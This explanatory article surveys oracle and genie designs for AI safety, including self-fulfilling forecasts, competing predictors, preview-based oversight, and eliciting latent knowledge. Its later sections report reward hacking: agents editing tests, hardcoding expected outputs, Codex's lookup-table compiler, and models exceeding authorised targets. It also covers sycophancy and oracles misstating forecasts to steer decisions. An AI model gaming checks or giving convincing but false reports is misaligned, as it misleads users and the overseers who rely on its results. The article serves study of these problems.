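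For example, one company would make a profit of 6 if nobody published a forecast, so a well-trained counterfactual oracle answers 6. Publishing a forecast *x* changes the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*x*, so publishing 6 raises it to 7.8, and publishing 7.8 instead would raise it to 8.88. The published forecast matches the resulting profit only at 10.5, the solution of *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*. The oracle's answer is correct for the question it was trained on, but an investor who takes 6 as a forecast of the actual profit will underestimate it by 1.8.

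Heitzig's main objection to the design, in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), is that people ask a question in order to read the answer, so an answer that assumes they never learn it describes the wrong world. The objection is strong for company profits and bank runs, but weak when publishing the answer barely affects the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather. A counterfactual answer can also be useful as a warning, because a government may want to know how many people would fall ill if nobody took precautions.

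The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can score without being manipulated. If a hospital asks whether a new cancer drug works, someone must run the trial even after an erasure, when nobody knows what the oracle said. Otherwise the oracle has no reason to answer correctly. The hospital also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure and read that answer, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which the second answer had changed people's behaviour. Builders can ask many questions at once and add up the scores from a single erasure. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, later built a counterfactual oracle within a more general method, in which an AI plans for a deliberately altered model of the world.

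### Choosing from a short list

People read every answer from Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, but they limit it to a list of answers that they have good reason to think harmless. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or every message too short to plausibly persuade someone to release the machine.

For example, the list might name companies, with the oracle choosing the one whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward is

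(*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the chosen company's actual rank. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. If it valued later rewards too, it could give a series of harmless answers that were dangerous in combination, just as a million yes-or-no answers can spell out the code of a genie.

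The same danger arises with several oracles. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but need one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could give half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the result.

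People can ask a low-bandwidth oracle some questions that no machine could score, because they see its answer and can judge the results themselves. For example, to find the most promising research project, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. Their judgment can be entirely subjective, though this introduces the problems of rewards based on human approval.

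Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent self-fulfilling ones. An oracle that could only answer "run" or "no run" when asked whether the bank will suffer a run would be right 99 per cent of the time if it said "run" and 95 per cent if it said "no run", so it would say "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one. This design works worst on questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

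### Competition between predictors

A forecast usually affects the world through how people respond to it, so another approach is to ask the oracle what would happen after each possible action. In the Covid-19 example, the oracle could report that a wave will come if the government doesn't order distancing, and that no wave will come if it does. Both statements stay true whatever the government decides, provided the forecast has no other effect.

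But now the oracle can influence which action people choose. Suppose a hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible, and treatment A cures 50 per cent while treatment B cures 25 per cent. If the oracle reports both figures accurately, the hospital chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead reports 20 per cent for A, the hospital chooses B, and the error falls to about 0.19. The false figure is never tested because the hospital doesn't use A. This example comes from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Hudson discusses it, as do Boeken and colleagues.

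Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. Choosing a more predictable treatment no longer raises a predictor's score, because the term *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every predictor and cancels out.

Suppose both predictors forecast that A cures 20 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Under the optimistic rule, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment and picks the best treatment. If one predictor switches to the true figure, the hospital chooses A. That predictor's expected squared error is then 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so it gains 0.09. A predictor can also gain when its rival exaggerates. If one predicts that B cures 60 per cent, the hospital chooses B, and the other gains about 0.12 by reporting the true 25 per cent.

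Hudson proved that under these rules the hospital always chooses the treatment it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and gets honest forecasts for that treatment. The proof assumes that the predictors all know these probabilities and have reached an equilibrium, where none could gain by changing its forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all predictors, actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Forecasts for treatments the hospital rejects may still be wrong, although choosing at random among acceptable treatments gives the predictors a reason to be honest about those too.

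The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks only which restaurant to visit. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal could lead the professor to order something cheaper, which would make the forecast true. For the bank, a regulator could list the possible announcements as actions and ask privately for the probability of a run after each. The predictors would report 5 per cent for the calm announcement and 99 per cent for the alarming one, and neither would gain by steering the regulator towards panic.

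Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose whichever action looked best. Hudson deliberately rewarded predictors during training for influencing that choice. Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the chosen actions, but its overall accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

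Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in predictors that had already learned it. When the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of one model, this training reduced manipulation faster than removing the reward for influence did. Hudson called for tests in more complex settings, especially with real data, and for theory covering predictors with different information. Competition can't expose a fact that every predictor lacks, because none of them can gain by correcting the others.

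Boeken and colleagues cite Hudson's method as one way around their own proof that ordinary scoring rules can fail even for forecasts tied to actions. They propose another, which removes the reward for predictability directly by subtracting an estimate of *p*(1 − *p*) from the squared error. With *n* outcomes under the same forecast *q*, and an observed frequency *f*, the estimated inaccuracy is

(*f* − *q*)² − *f*(1 − *f*)/(*n* − 1).

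If 20 similar but separate banks receive a forecast of 5 per cent and one suffers a run, the estimate is about −0.0025. The estimate averages zero for accurate forecasts, whether calm or alarming. But the formula needs at least two outcomes, and a single bank supplies only one. Even with enough data, this scoring would give an oracle no reason to prefer the calm forecast to the alarming one, so something else would have to decide which to publish.

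### Letting outside code choose the forecast

In the Scientist AI design, the scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the Predictor, makes that decision. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor treat publication as an intervention, meaning a change made to the world from outside. Given a question such as "How likely is a run if the system publishes a forecast of 99 per cent?", it returns a probability.

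If the Predictor treats publication as an intervention, the forecast can change its estimates of what depositors will do next but not its estimates of the bank's past. If it treated the forecast as ordinary evidence, it might reason that a system would publish 99 per cent only if the bank were already in trouble.

The scaffold then looks for values of *q* that satisfy

*q* = *Q*(run | context, do(publish *q*)),

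where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. For the original bank it would find 5 per cent and 99 per cent. It chooses between them by a criterion that people have written down and audited, such as the lower predicted probability of harm, and so publishes 5 per cent. If no value fits, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest. In the Covid-19 example that would be a forecast of 50 per cent, which would still be wrong by 50 percentage points, so withholding the forecast would seem wiser.

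Since training ignores the effects of the Predictor's answers, it doesn't reward the Predictor for making a bank run easier to predict. The system as a whole still influences depositors when it publishes the calm forecast, but it chooses that forecast by a criterion that people can read and change.

Heitzig objects to publishing a single forecast when several are self-consistent. For example, a founder might ask how likely her start-up is to succeed when forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each become accurate if announced. By picking one, the system would help decide the company's future, though nothing in her question determines which to pick. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on any part of it. This rule is fixed in advance, so the system doesn't choose the answer. If publication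 has no effect on the outcome, the set contains a single ordinary forecast.

Suppose the start-up has a 40 per cent chance if the system declines to answer. If the system must answer with an interval, and people react to a range no more extremely than to the numbers within it, Heitzig's rule gives 10 to 40 per cent. The upper end is the chance without an answer, and the lower end is the self-consistent forecast that the founder would reach by asking repeatedly. This range leaves out the two optimistic forecasts. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast gives 10 to 90 per cent in Heitzig's worked example, which treats the forecasts evenly but tells the founder very little. Heitzig offers the rule as a possible criterion for the scaffold, but acknowledges that the scaffold publishes one output and the rule produces a set.

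Both proposals depend on knowing how people would react to forecasts they never see. Heitzig lists this as an open question, because only the published answer's effects can be observed. Bengio and colleagues assume that the causal laws behind past events also govern future ones, and suggest adding small artificial cases of performative prediction to the training data. If the Predictor's estimate of how depositors would react to an alarming forecast is wrong, publishing the calm one will never reveal the error.

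## How a genie understands an order

A doctor who tells a genie "cure this patient's cancer" leaves most of the job unstated. Before acting, the genie must decide what counts as a cure, what it must not damage and when the job is done. An oracle leaves some of these decisions to the people who read its answer, but a genie that misreads the order acts on its mistake unless it stops to ask.

Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* divides the problem into stages. The genie must first recognise which outcomes fulfil the task. "No tumour on the scan" would be a poor description of a successful operation, because it also fits a patient who died during it. The genie must then find a plan that reaches one of the right outcomes without bad side effects, and the user must be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

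Deciding when to stop is difficult. A genie that maximised the probability of a cure would never finish, because one more scan or reserve drug would always raise the probability slightly. Arbital therefore requires that extra effort stop counting as an improvement once the task is complete. The doctor might define completion as five years without signs of disease, and set a limit on spending. Researchers have also proposed "low impact" genies, which try to change as little as possible beyond the task. Yudkowsky warned that a naive version might take extreme measures to prevent everything else in the world from changing.

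### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks genies on six levels by how well they model what their users want and believe. Genies at each level would interpret the cancer order differently.

A genie at the lowest level does not understand human intentions. It looks for any plan that removes the tumour, so the doctor has to examine every plan for every kind of harm and veto those that would kill the patient. The genie learns little from a veto, since its next plan might leave the patient blind.

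The next level is "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike". This genie has a general notion of human health and knows that people care about it, so it plans to seal any blood vessels it cuts, though nobody mentioned them. The doctor has fewer bad plans to reject but must still look for harms outside the genie's notion of health, such as a treatment that bankrupts the patient's family.

At "Do What You Know I Understood", the genie also models what the doctor believes. If the doctor assumes that the patient will still be able to have children, but the genie expects the treatment to prevent this, the genie tells the doctor, who then has to decide whether it matters.

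A genie at the "Do What I Know I Mean" level has a psychological model of its user, perhaps learned from a large collection of online writing. It infers that the purpose of the doctor's order is to make the patient healthier, so it rejects a treatment that would clear the tumour but leave the patient bedridden. The doctor then has to check the inferred purpose, because this patient might accept months in bed to live until a daughter's wedding.

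"Do What I Don't Know I Mean" goes further, because the genie notices when some fact would change the doctor's mind. For example, the tumour might be growing so slowly that treatment would do more harm than leaving it alone. Arbital recommends that the genie warn the doctor, unless people have strong grounds to trust its model, rather than act on the order it thinks a better-informed doctor would have given. The doctor can then check the fact.

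The highest level is extrapolated volition, where the genie does what the doctor, or everyone, would ask for with more knowledge and better judgment. This makes it almost a sovereign, and it might spend the money on other patients. People could no longer find a mistake by comparing the plan with the order, so they would have to check the method of extrapolation before switching the genie on.

Moving up the hierarchy saves the user work but adds risks. A detailed model of human wishes is a complicated goal, so it is harder to train and more likely to break. An accurate model of the user would also make deception easier if something else went wrong. Arbital suggests that it may be safer to use such a model only to flag problems in plans that a simpler process produced.

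Arbital also describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where the genie is right so often that its user stops checking. Suppose a hospital gives 10,000 orders a year. A genie that understands 99 per cent of them correctly gets 100 wrong, but a doctor who has seen dozens of good plans in a row may stop reading them closely. At 99.999999 per cent, the hospital could expect one mistake in 10,000 years, and skipping the check would be reasonable.

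### Why limited tasks looked easier

Advocates of task-directed AI hoped to avoid the top of the hierarchy. Describing a safe cure for one patient is hard, but it may be much easier than describing everything people value. A genie can also ask questions during the job, and its makers can limit its abilities to what the job requires. Arbital suggests that choosing a genie over a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

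Yudkowsky's argument for this rests on the difference between avoiding harm and avoiding side effects. A genie that avoids only harm needs an accurate account of what people consider harmful, but one that avoids side effects in general can use a cruder rule, as long as it reports any large effects it expects and lets the user judge them. The cruder rule would prevent some harmless effects and cause some unnecessary checks, but these drawbacks are tolerable. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build. He also allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case a genie would be only slightly easier.

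The crude rule of avoiding side effects works poorly for chemotherapy, which damages healthy tissue throughout the body. A genie following the rule would either reject the treatment or send the doctor a long list of warnings. To shorten the list, the genie would need to know which injuries the doctor considers acceptable, and that requires some of the understanding of human values that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

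### What a preview leaves out

To catch misunderstandings before they do damage, the genie is supposed to preview its plan and the likely results, then wait for approval. Suppose the patient is a violinist and the most effective drug often damages hearing. A genie that knows how much her hearing matters will choose another drug, so the preview adds nothing. If it suspects that hearing might matter, it can mention the risk and the doctor can refuse. But if it considers hearing loss trivial, it may describe survival rates and kidney function at length and leave out hearing, and the doctor will approve the plan without learning about its worst effect.

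This is why Grace doubted in *Superintelligence 15* that previews would catch the worst cases. The doctor could ask about hearing, but would first have to think of the question.

A genie that reports differences between its own expectations and the doctor's might catch this case. It would only have to know that the doctor expects the violinist to keep her hearing, not how much she values it. But a complicated treatment will differ from the doctor's expectations in thousands of small ways. To choose which differences to report, the genie again needs some idea of what matters.

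In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that a summary may also make a plan look as attractive as possible. Training a system on people's approval could encourage this.

### Asking the user or predicting the answer

If previews and questions take too much of the user's time, a genie might instead predict what the user would say. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated this in comments on Arbital's entry about task-directed AI.

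Christiano proposed starting with a genie that is safe when it consults its user, and turning it into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the original would consult the user, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the user's response and acts on that prediction. Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have failed too. He also claimed, more strongly, that the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong.

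He wanted this because people making a long-term decision may need advice from other AI systems, each of which needs human decisions of its own. If every decision required three more, the fifth round would generate 243 decisions. Christiano thought that a genie restricted in this way would be at an enormous disadvantage, and that the restriction added little safety. A system doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its user would not order it to kill anyone. He expected most errors to produce slightly unwelcome results, not an intelligent pursuit of alien goals.

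Yudkowsky accepted most of the first claim but doubted that early genies could predict well enough. In his example, a person can see into ten barrels and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" for each. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the data, but to the person it is an obvious mistake. Human values might contain similar surprises, and a case unlike any before would then mislead even a careful predictor.

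He also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose that in each round of treatment there is a 1 per cent chance that the doctor would say "stop and check her kidneys". The most likely response in any round is silence, so a pseudo-genie that always acted on the most likely response would never check. Over 100 independent rounds, though, a real doctor would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of speaking up at least once. The pseudo-genie could instead draw responses at random according to their predicted probabilities, and would then order a check about as often as the doctor. But a real doctor would tend to speak up when the patient looked ill, so random checks would help only if the predictions also reflected those signs.

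A third objection was that a genie searching through many proposals for one its user would approve may find one the user would approve by mistake. The genie's prediction would be correct, but the result could still be fatal. This doesn't refute Christiano's claim, because the original genie would have got the same mistaken approval by asking. It is an objection to relying on approval at all, whether the genie predicts it or asks for it.

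Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a genie with accurate enough predictions wouldn't need to keep asking. Christiano thought any system able to carry out instructions well would already have most of that accuracy. Yudkowsky thought a low-impact genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making and its effects on society.

### Passing the test without doing the task

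Arbital's *Task identification problem* raised the possibility that users would be unable to describe a task to a genie in words and would have to train it on labelled examples. Today's language models have largely removed that worry, because they usually interpret a plain request as a person would. A model asked to help a cancer patient, for example, does not need to be taught that the patient should survive. However, coding agents that apparently understand a request still sometimes write code that passes the tests without doing what the user asked.

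*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. In one task, a function should have returned 2, but a test required 3. The instructions took priority and prohibited changes to the tests, so any agent that passed had disobeyed. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in a set based on realistic software projects, but only 2.9 per cent in a similar set based on short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected value, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

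Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of this. On another set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under looser instructions, but only 1 per cent of the time with instructions to stop and explain any faulty test. The stricter wording did not significantly change its performance on the ordinary problems, so GPT-5 could evidently recognise the conflict when told to look for it.

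On a second set of software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent when it could end the job by calling for a person. This supports Yudkowsky's preference for genies that ask, although the same option reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied tasks that agents could complete honestly. Agents had to build 30 programs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined those features without adding any new requirements. The researchers measured the gap

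Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_hidden,

where each *s* is the fraction of tests the program passed.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden results was 21 percentage points for programs with reference versions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, but the fit was loose (*R*² = 0.21), so size alone is a poor predictor of how a given program will do.

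In the most blatant case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to build a compiler for the programming language C. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up answers in that table, so it passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program directing Codex chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

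Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, partly because the code for grouping records couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which is too strong, since an honest programmer who left bugs would produce a gap too. Either way, the user is misled, because the program passes the visible tests but doesn't work.

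More thorough tests do not reliably narrow the gap. When agents could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

More capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* but had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, probably because the tasks differ. An honest agent can't pass an impossible test however skilled it is, but skill does help an agent build a working database.

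### Whether literal readings will return

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that current models interpret orders sensibly because they learned mainly by imitating people. He gives made-up numbers for a model's chance of producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after it has learned to predict human text, 1 per cent after training on approval, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. On these figures, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases, and the model learns human habits of interpretation through that imitation.

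Reinforcement learning on automatically marked problems strengthens whatever behaviour the marking code rewards, even if its programmers intended something else. Byrnes expects common sense to weaken as this kind of training grows relative to imitation. He is mainly concerned about a future kind of AI that would learn its behaviour entirely from rewards. If the reward code checked only for a tumour on a scan, such an AI could take "cure" to mean producing a scan that shows no tumour.

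One reply is that pushing a chatbot too hard towards a reward usually produces harmless gibberish. Byrnes answers that this happens because current reinforcement learning is weak. He thinks a method strong enough to create a capable agent from scratch would create one that competently pursued the wrong goal. Experiments on today's models can't settle the question, because those models were all trained by imitation first.

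They do offer some support for his narrower claim about language models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment where they could cheat, then tested them on other programming problems. Cheating increased in every model, and after reinforcement learning one model cheated in 41 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests. But imitation contributed too, since according to Zhao and colleagues, the study found that 1 per cent of cheating examples in the earlier training data was enough to prepare models to cheat far more during reinforcement learning.

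Results from larger models in 2026 don't show a steady decline in good behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rates were 20 and 37.5 per cent respectively. After an earlier incident, OpenAI tested whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Byrnes had expected developers to lose less good behaviour for each gain in competence by fixing faulty marking code, but he doubted that they could eliminate the loss.

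### From answering to acting

Developers have moved to agents despite these problems. Quillette (2024) counts ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as an oracle. A year later, users could connect custom versions of ChatGPT to outside actions, and Quillette counts these as genies. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a description of "dots", always-on agents "built to handle everything", to its safety documentation. Unlike Bostrom's genie, an always-on agent may not pause between orders.

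As Gwern predicted, people will pay for AI that acts. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, observes that AI companies build agents because their users want them. Gwern also argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will give better answers than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering, so in principle it should never be less capable than one. That argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns capability, not safety.

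Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as machines get faster. Suppose an agent takes nine hours to do a job and a person spends one hour checking it. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes about 1.09 hours, and checking accounts for 92 per cent of it. Nearly all further savings have to come from shortening the check. Gwern points to chess, where human players once improved the moves that computers suggested. By about 2007, the people in human-computer teams were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

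Grace noted that the delay from human oversight depends on how often a person has to step in. Checking once a day on an agent that does a great deal between checks would add little delay, while approving every internal decision would be very slow. In software, agents now produce more code than any developer can review. According to Zhao and colleagues, developers therefore rely on automated tests to judge whether a program meets its specification, and the agent works towards passing those same tests.

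## Why training on human judgement rewards convincing answers

Many of the questions people most want to ask an oracle have no automated test. For example, no program can confirm that a new cancer drug will still be safe after twenty years. To train an oracle on such questions, developers have to use human evaluators. The oracle then earns full reward for any answer the evaluator accepts, even a wrong one, and nothing for a correct answer the evaluator rejects.

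If people ask the oracle for reasons as a precaution, training shapes those reasons too, because they are part of the output. Suppose the oracle writes ten pages on why the drug will work, and a chemist checks the argument before giving a mark. Citing a relevant trial may raise the mark, but so may a confident tone or leaving out an awkward result in mice. Training strengthens whatever raised the mark and has no separate signal for whether the drug works. The central worry about such an oracle is that training selects it for how well it makes the case for its answers.

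Asking for reasons still helps if it is harder to argue convincingly for a false answer than for a true one. This is usually the case when the chemist can check every step. It is less likely when the oracle knows far more chemistry than the chemist, because it then has more ways to write ten pages with no flaw the chemist can see.

### How selection finds the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose an oracle drafts several answers to a question, an evaluator rates each draft out of ten, and the oracle returns the one with the highest rating. Half of the oracle's possible drafts are right, and the evaluator rates these 7. Another 49 per cent are wrong and get 3. The remaining 1 per cent are wrong but so well argued that they get 9. The evaluator is good, because given one right draft and one wrong one, it prefers the right one 98 per cent of the time.

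The oracle returns a right answer if at least one draft gets 7 and none gets 9. With *n* independent drafts, the probability of this is

0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

| Number of drafts | Chance that the top-rated draft is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The first few extra drafts help because they raise the chance that at least one is right. Beyond six, each extra draft mostly adds another chance of getting a wrong draft rated 9. A better evaluator only delays the decline in accuracy. If one draft in 1,000 were wrong and rated 9, instead of one in 100, the oracle would be right about 90 per cent of the time with 100 drafts and 37 per cent with 1,000.

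Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar pattern in real systems. For each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem, reward models (AI systems trained to score answers) rated 10,000 answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of candidate answers grew.

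They explain this by comparing the best correct answer with the best wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of *n* scores lies roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean. Let correct answers have mean *μ*_c and standard deviation *σ*_c, and wrong answers *μ*_w and *σ*_w. If wrong answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, the best of them catches up at about

*n** = exp[(*μ*_c − *μ*_w)² / (2(*σ*_w − *σ*_c)²)].

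Suppose correct answers average 7 and wrong ones 4, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Then *n** is about 90. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.5 instead of 2, *n** would be about 65 million, so nobody would see the decline.

Yano and colleagues also tested a rule that estimates *n** from the scores alone and stops drawing candidates there. It improved accuracy when drawing more candidates would have lowered it. However, the rule assumes that the group of answers with the higher average score is the correct one, which is in doubt for questions beyond the evaluator's understanding.

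### From selecting answers to training a system

Reinforcement learning adjusts the system instead of discarding drafts, but it can have much the same effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed a standard form of training on human preferences, which maximises reward while penalising departures from the original model. Its ideal result is

*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) e^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*,

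where *π*₀(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward, *β* measures how hard training pushes towards reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With the ratings from the example above, the share of right answers rises from 50 per cent before training to 86 per cent at *β* = 1, then falls to 48 per cent at *β* = 2 and 11 per cent at *β* = 3. Right answers gain under weak pressure because only the average ratings matter there, and theirs is higher. As the pressure grows, the few wrong answers rated 9 come to outweigh all the others. A developer who tested the system at *β* = 1 would have good reason to think the training was working.

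Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, or agreement with a user's false belief. They proved that training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement is associated with a high value of e^(*βr*) among the original model's answers, and they traced this link to raters who favour agreement. In their experiments, the learned reward often favoured agreeing with the user over correcting them, and this predicted how the model's behaviour would change. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from rising.

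That remedy works for a fault that people have already identified and can measure. If a chemist wrongly accepts an argument about a drug because of a gap in their knowledge, nobody knows what to penalise.

### Keeping the user out of the maximisation

Yudkowsky, in *User maximization*, gives a rule for spotting the same danger in an AI's stated goal. If designers tell an AI to maximise a quantity that depends on what the user does, they have told it to optimise the user. The oracle that gains by steering people towards easy questions is one example. Another is a genie that maximises the probability of carrying out its user's instructions. Unless the formula treats the instructions as fixed, the genie gains by getting easier ones, so it might persuade a doctor to replace "cure this patient" with "keep this patient comfortable". In *User manipulation*, he adds that this incentive arises by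 default whenever achieving a goal involves dealing with people.

Arbital lists as unsolved the problem of how an AI could explain things to its programmers without maximising some measure of how well it has explained them. If a genie picks the explanation the doctor is most likely to approve of, the doctor's reaction becomes part of what it maximises.

Designers could instead fix the form of the report in advance. For example, they could require the genie to list the ten most probable side effects in order, regardless of how the doctor would react. The list would then not depend on the doctor's approval, but it also couldn't adapt to what this particular doctor finds hard to understand.

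### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system that gives a convincing wrong answer may contain the information needed for the right one. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to report that information.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" imagines an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow have represented the tampering. People therefore add a component called the reporter, which can use the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

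They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get perfect marks:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's internal model implies about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on every correctly labelled training example. They disagree only when the evidence would fool people, which is when the question matters most. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the direct translator.

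Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would favour the translator and, for each proposal, tried to construct a case in which it would fail. One proposal takes labels from somebody who knows more than the viewer. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws and a person secretly exploits one of them. That person knows what happened, while a viewer might check three other flaws and conclude that nothing was wrong. Training would penalise a reporter that imitated this viewer, but not one that imitated an extremely thorough viewer who checked all 100 flaws. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might still learn faster than people could follow.

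Other proposals penalise some property of the human simulator, such as its complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs something more like a dictionary, so this penalty might favour the translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model becomes more detailed. If the predictor describes the room atom by atom, the entry for "diamond" could be longer than the model of human reasoning.

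Another penalty would discourage the reporter from using calculations that come late in the prediction. The predictor has to work out whether the diamond is there before it can work out what the camera shows, so the translator should be able to answer earlier. But a thief might rig the camera and then wait for a chance to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although nobody can yet say whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalised for answering late could do best by saying the diamond is safe.

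Each counterexample shows that a method could fail, but gives little evidence of how often it would. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted a method that would keep working however capable AI became. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear account of why the problem is hard.

### The 2026 impossibility theorems

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems about the difficulty. They represent training as a network of variables, with arrows showing what influences what. The variables include the fact in question, the evidence, the system's answer and the evaluator's verdict. In place of the human simulator, they define an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would mark as right, whether or not it is correct. The evaluator may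 be a person or any other mechanism.

One example is a system that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, and the system learns to match the labels. People then want to use it on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Even if every label is right, they fit two policies equally well: judging whether the code is correct, and predicting what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers on code with bugs the engineer would miss.

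A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. An evaluator's mistake is learnable if the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the engineer has a blind spot for race conditions, which are bugs that appear when two parts of a program interfere with each other's timing, and marks code containing them as correct 80 per cent of the time. A system that recognises the bug can expect a reward of 0.8 for answering "correct" and 0.2 for answering "incorrect", so the dishonest answer gets the higher reward. If the engineer instead had no blind spot but mislabelled 10 per cent of all examples at random, the honest answer would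 get an average reward of 0.9 and the dishonest one 0.1. Predictable mistakes therefore reward dishonesty wherever they occur, but random mistakes can be fairly common without doing so.

The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable systems, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof formalises the code example. Both systems earn full reward on every training example, so the feedback favours neither.

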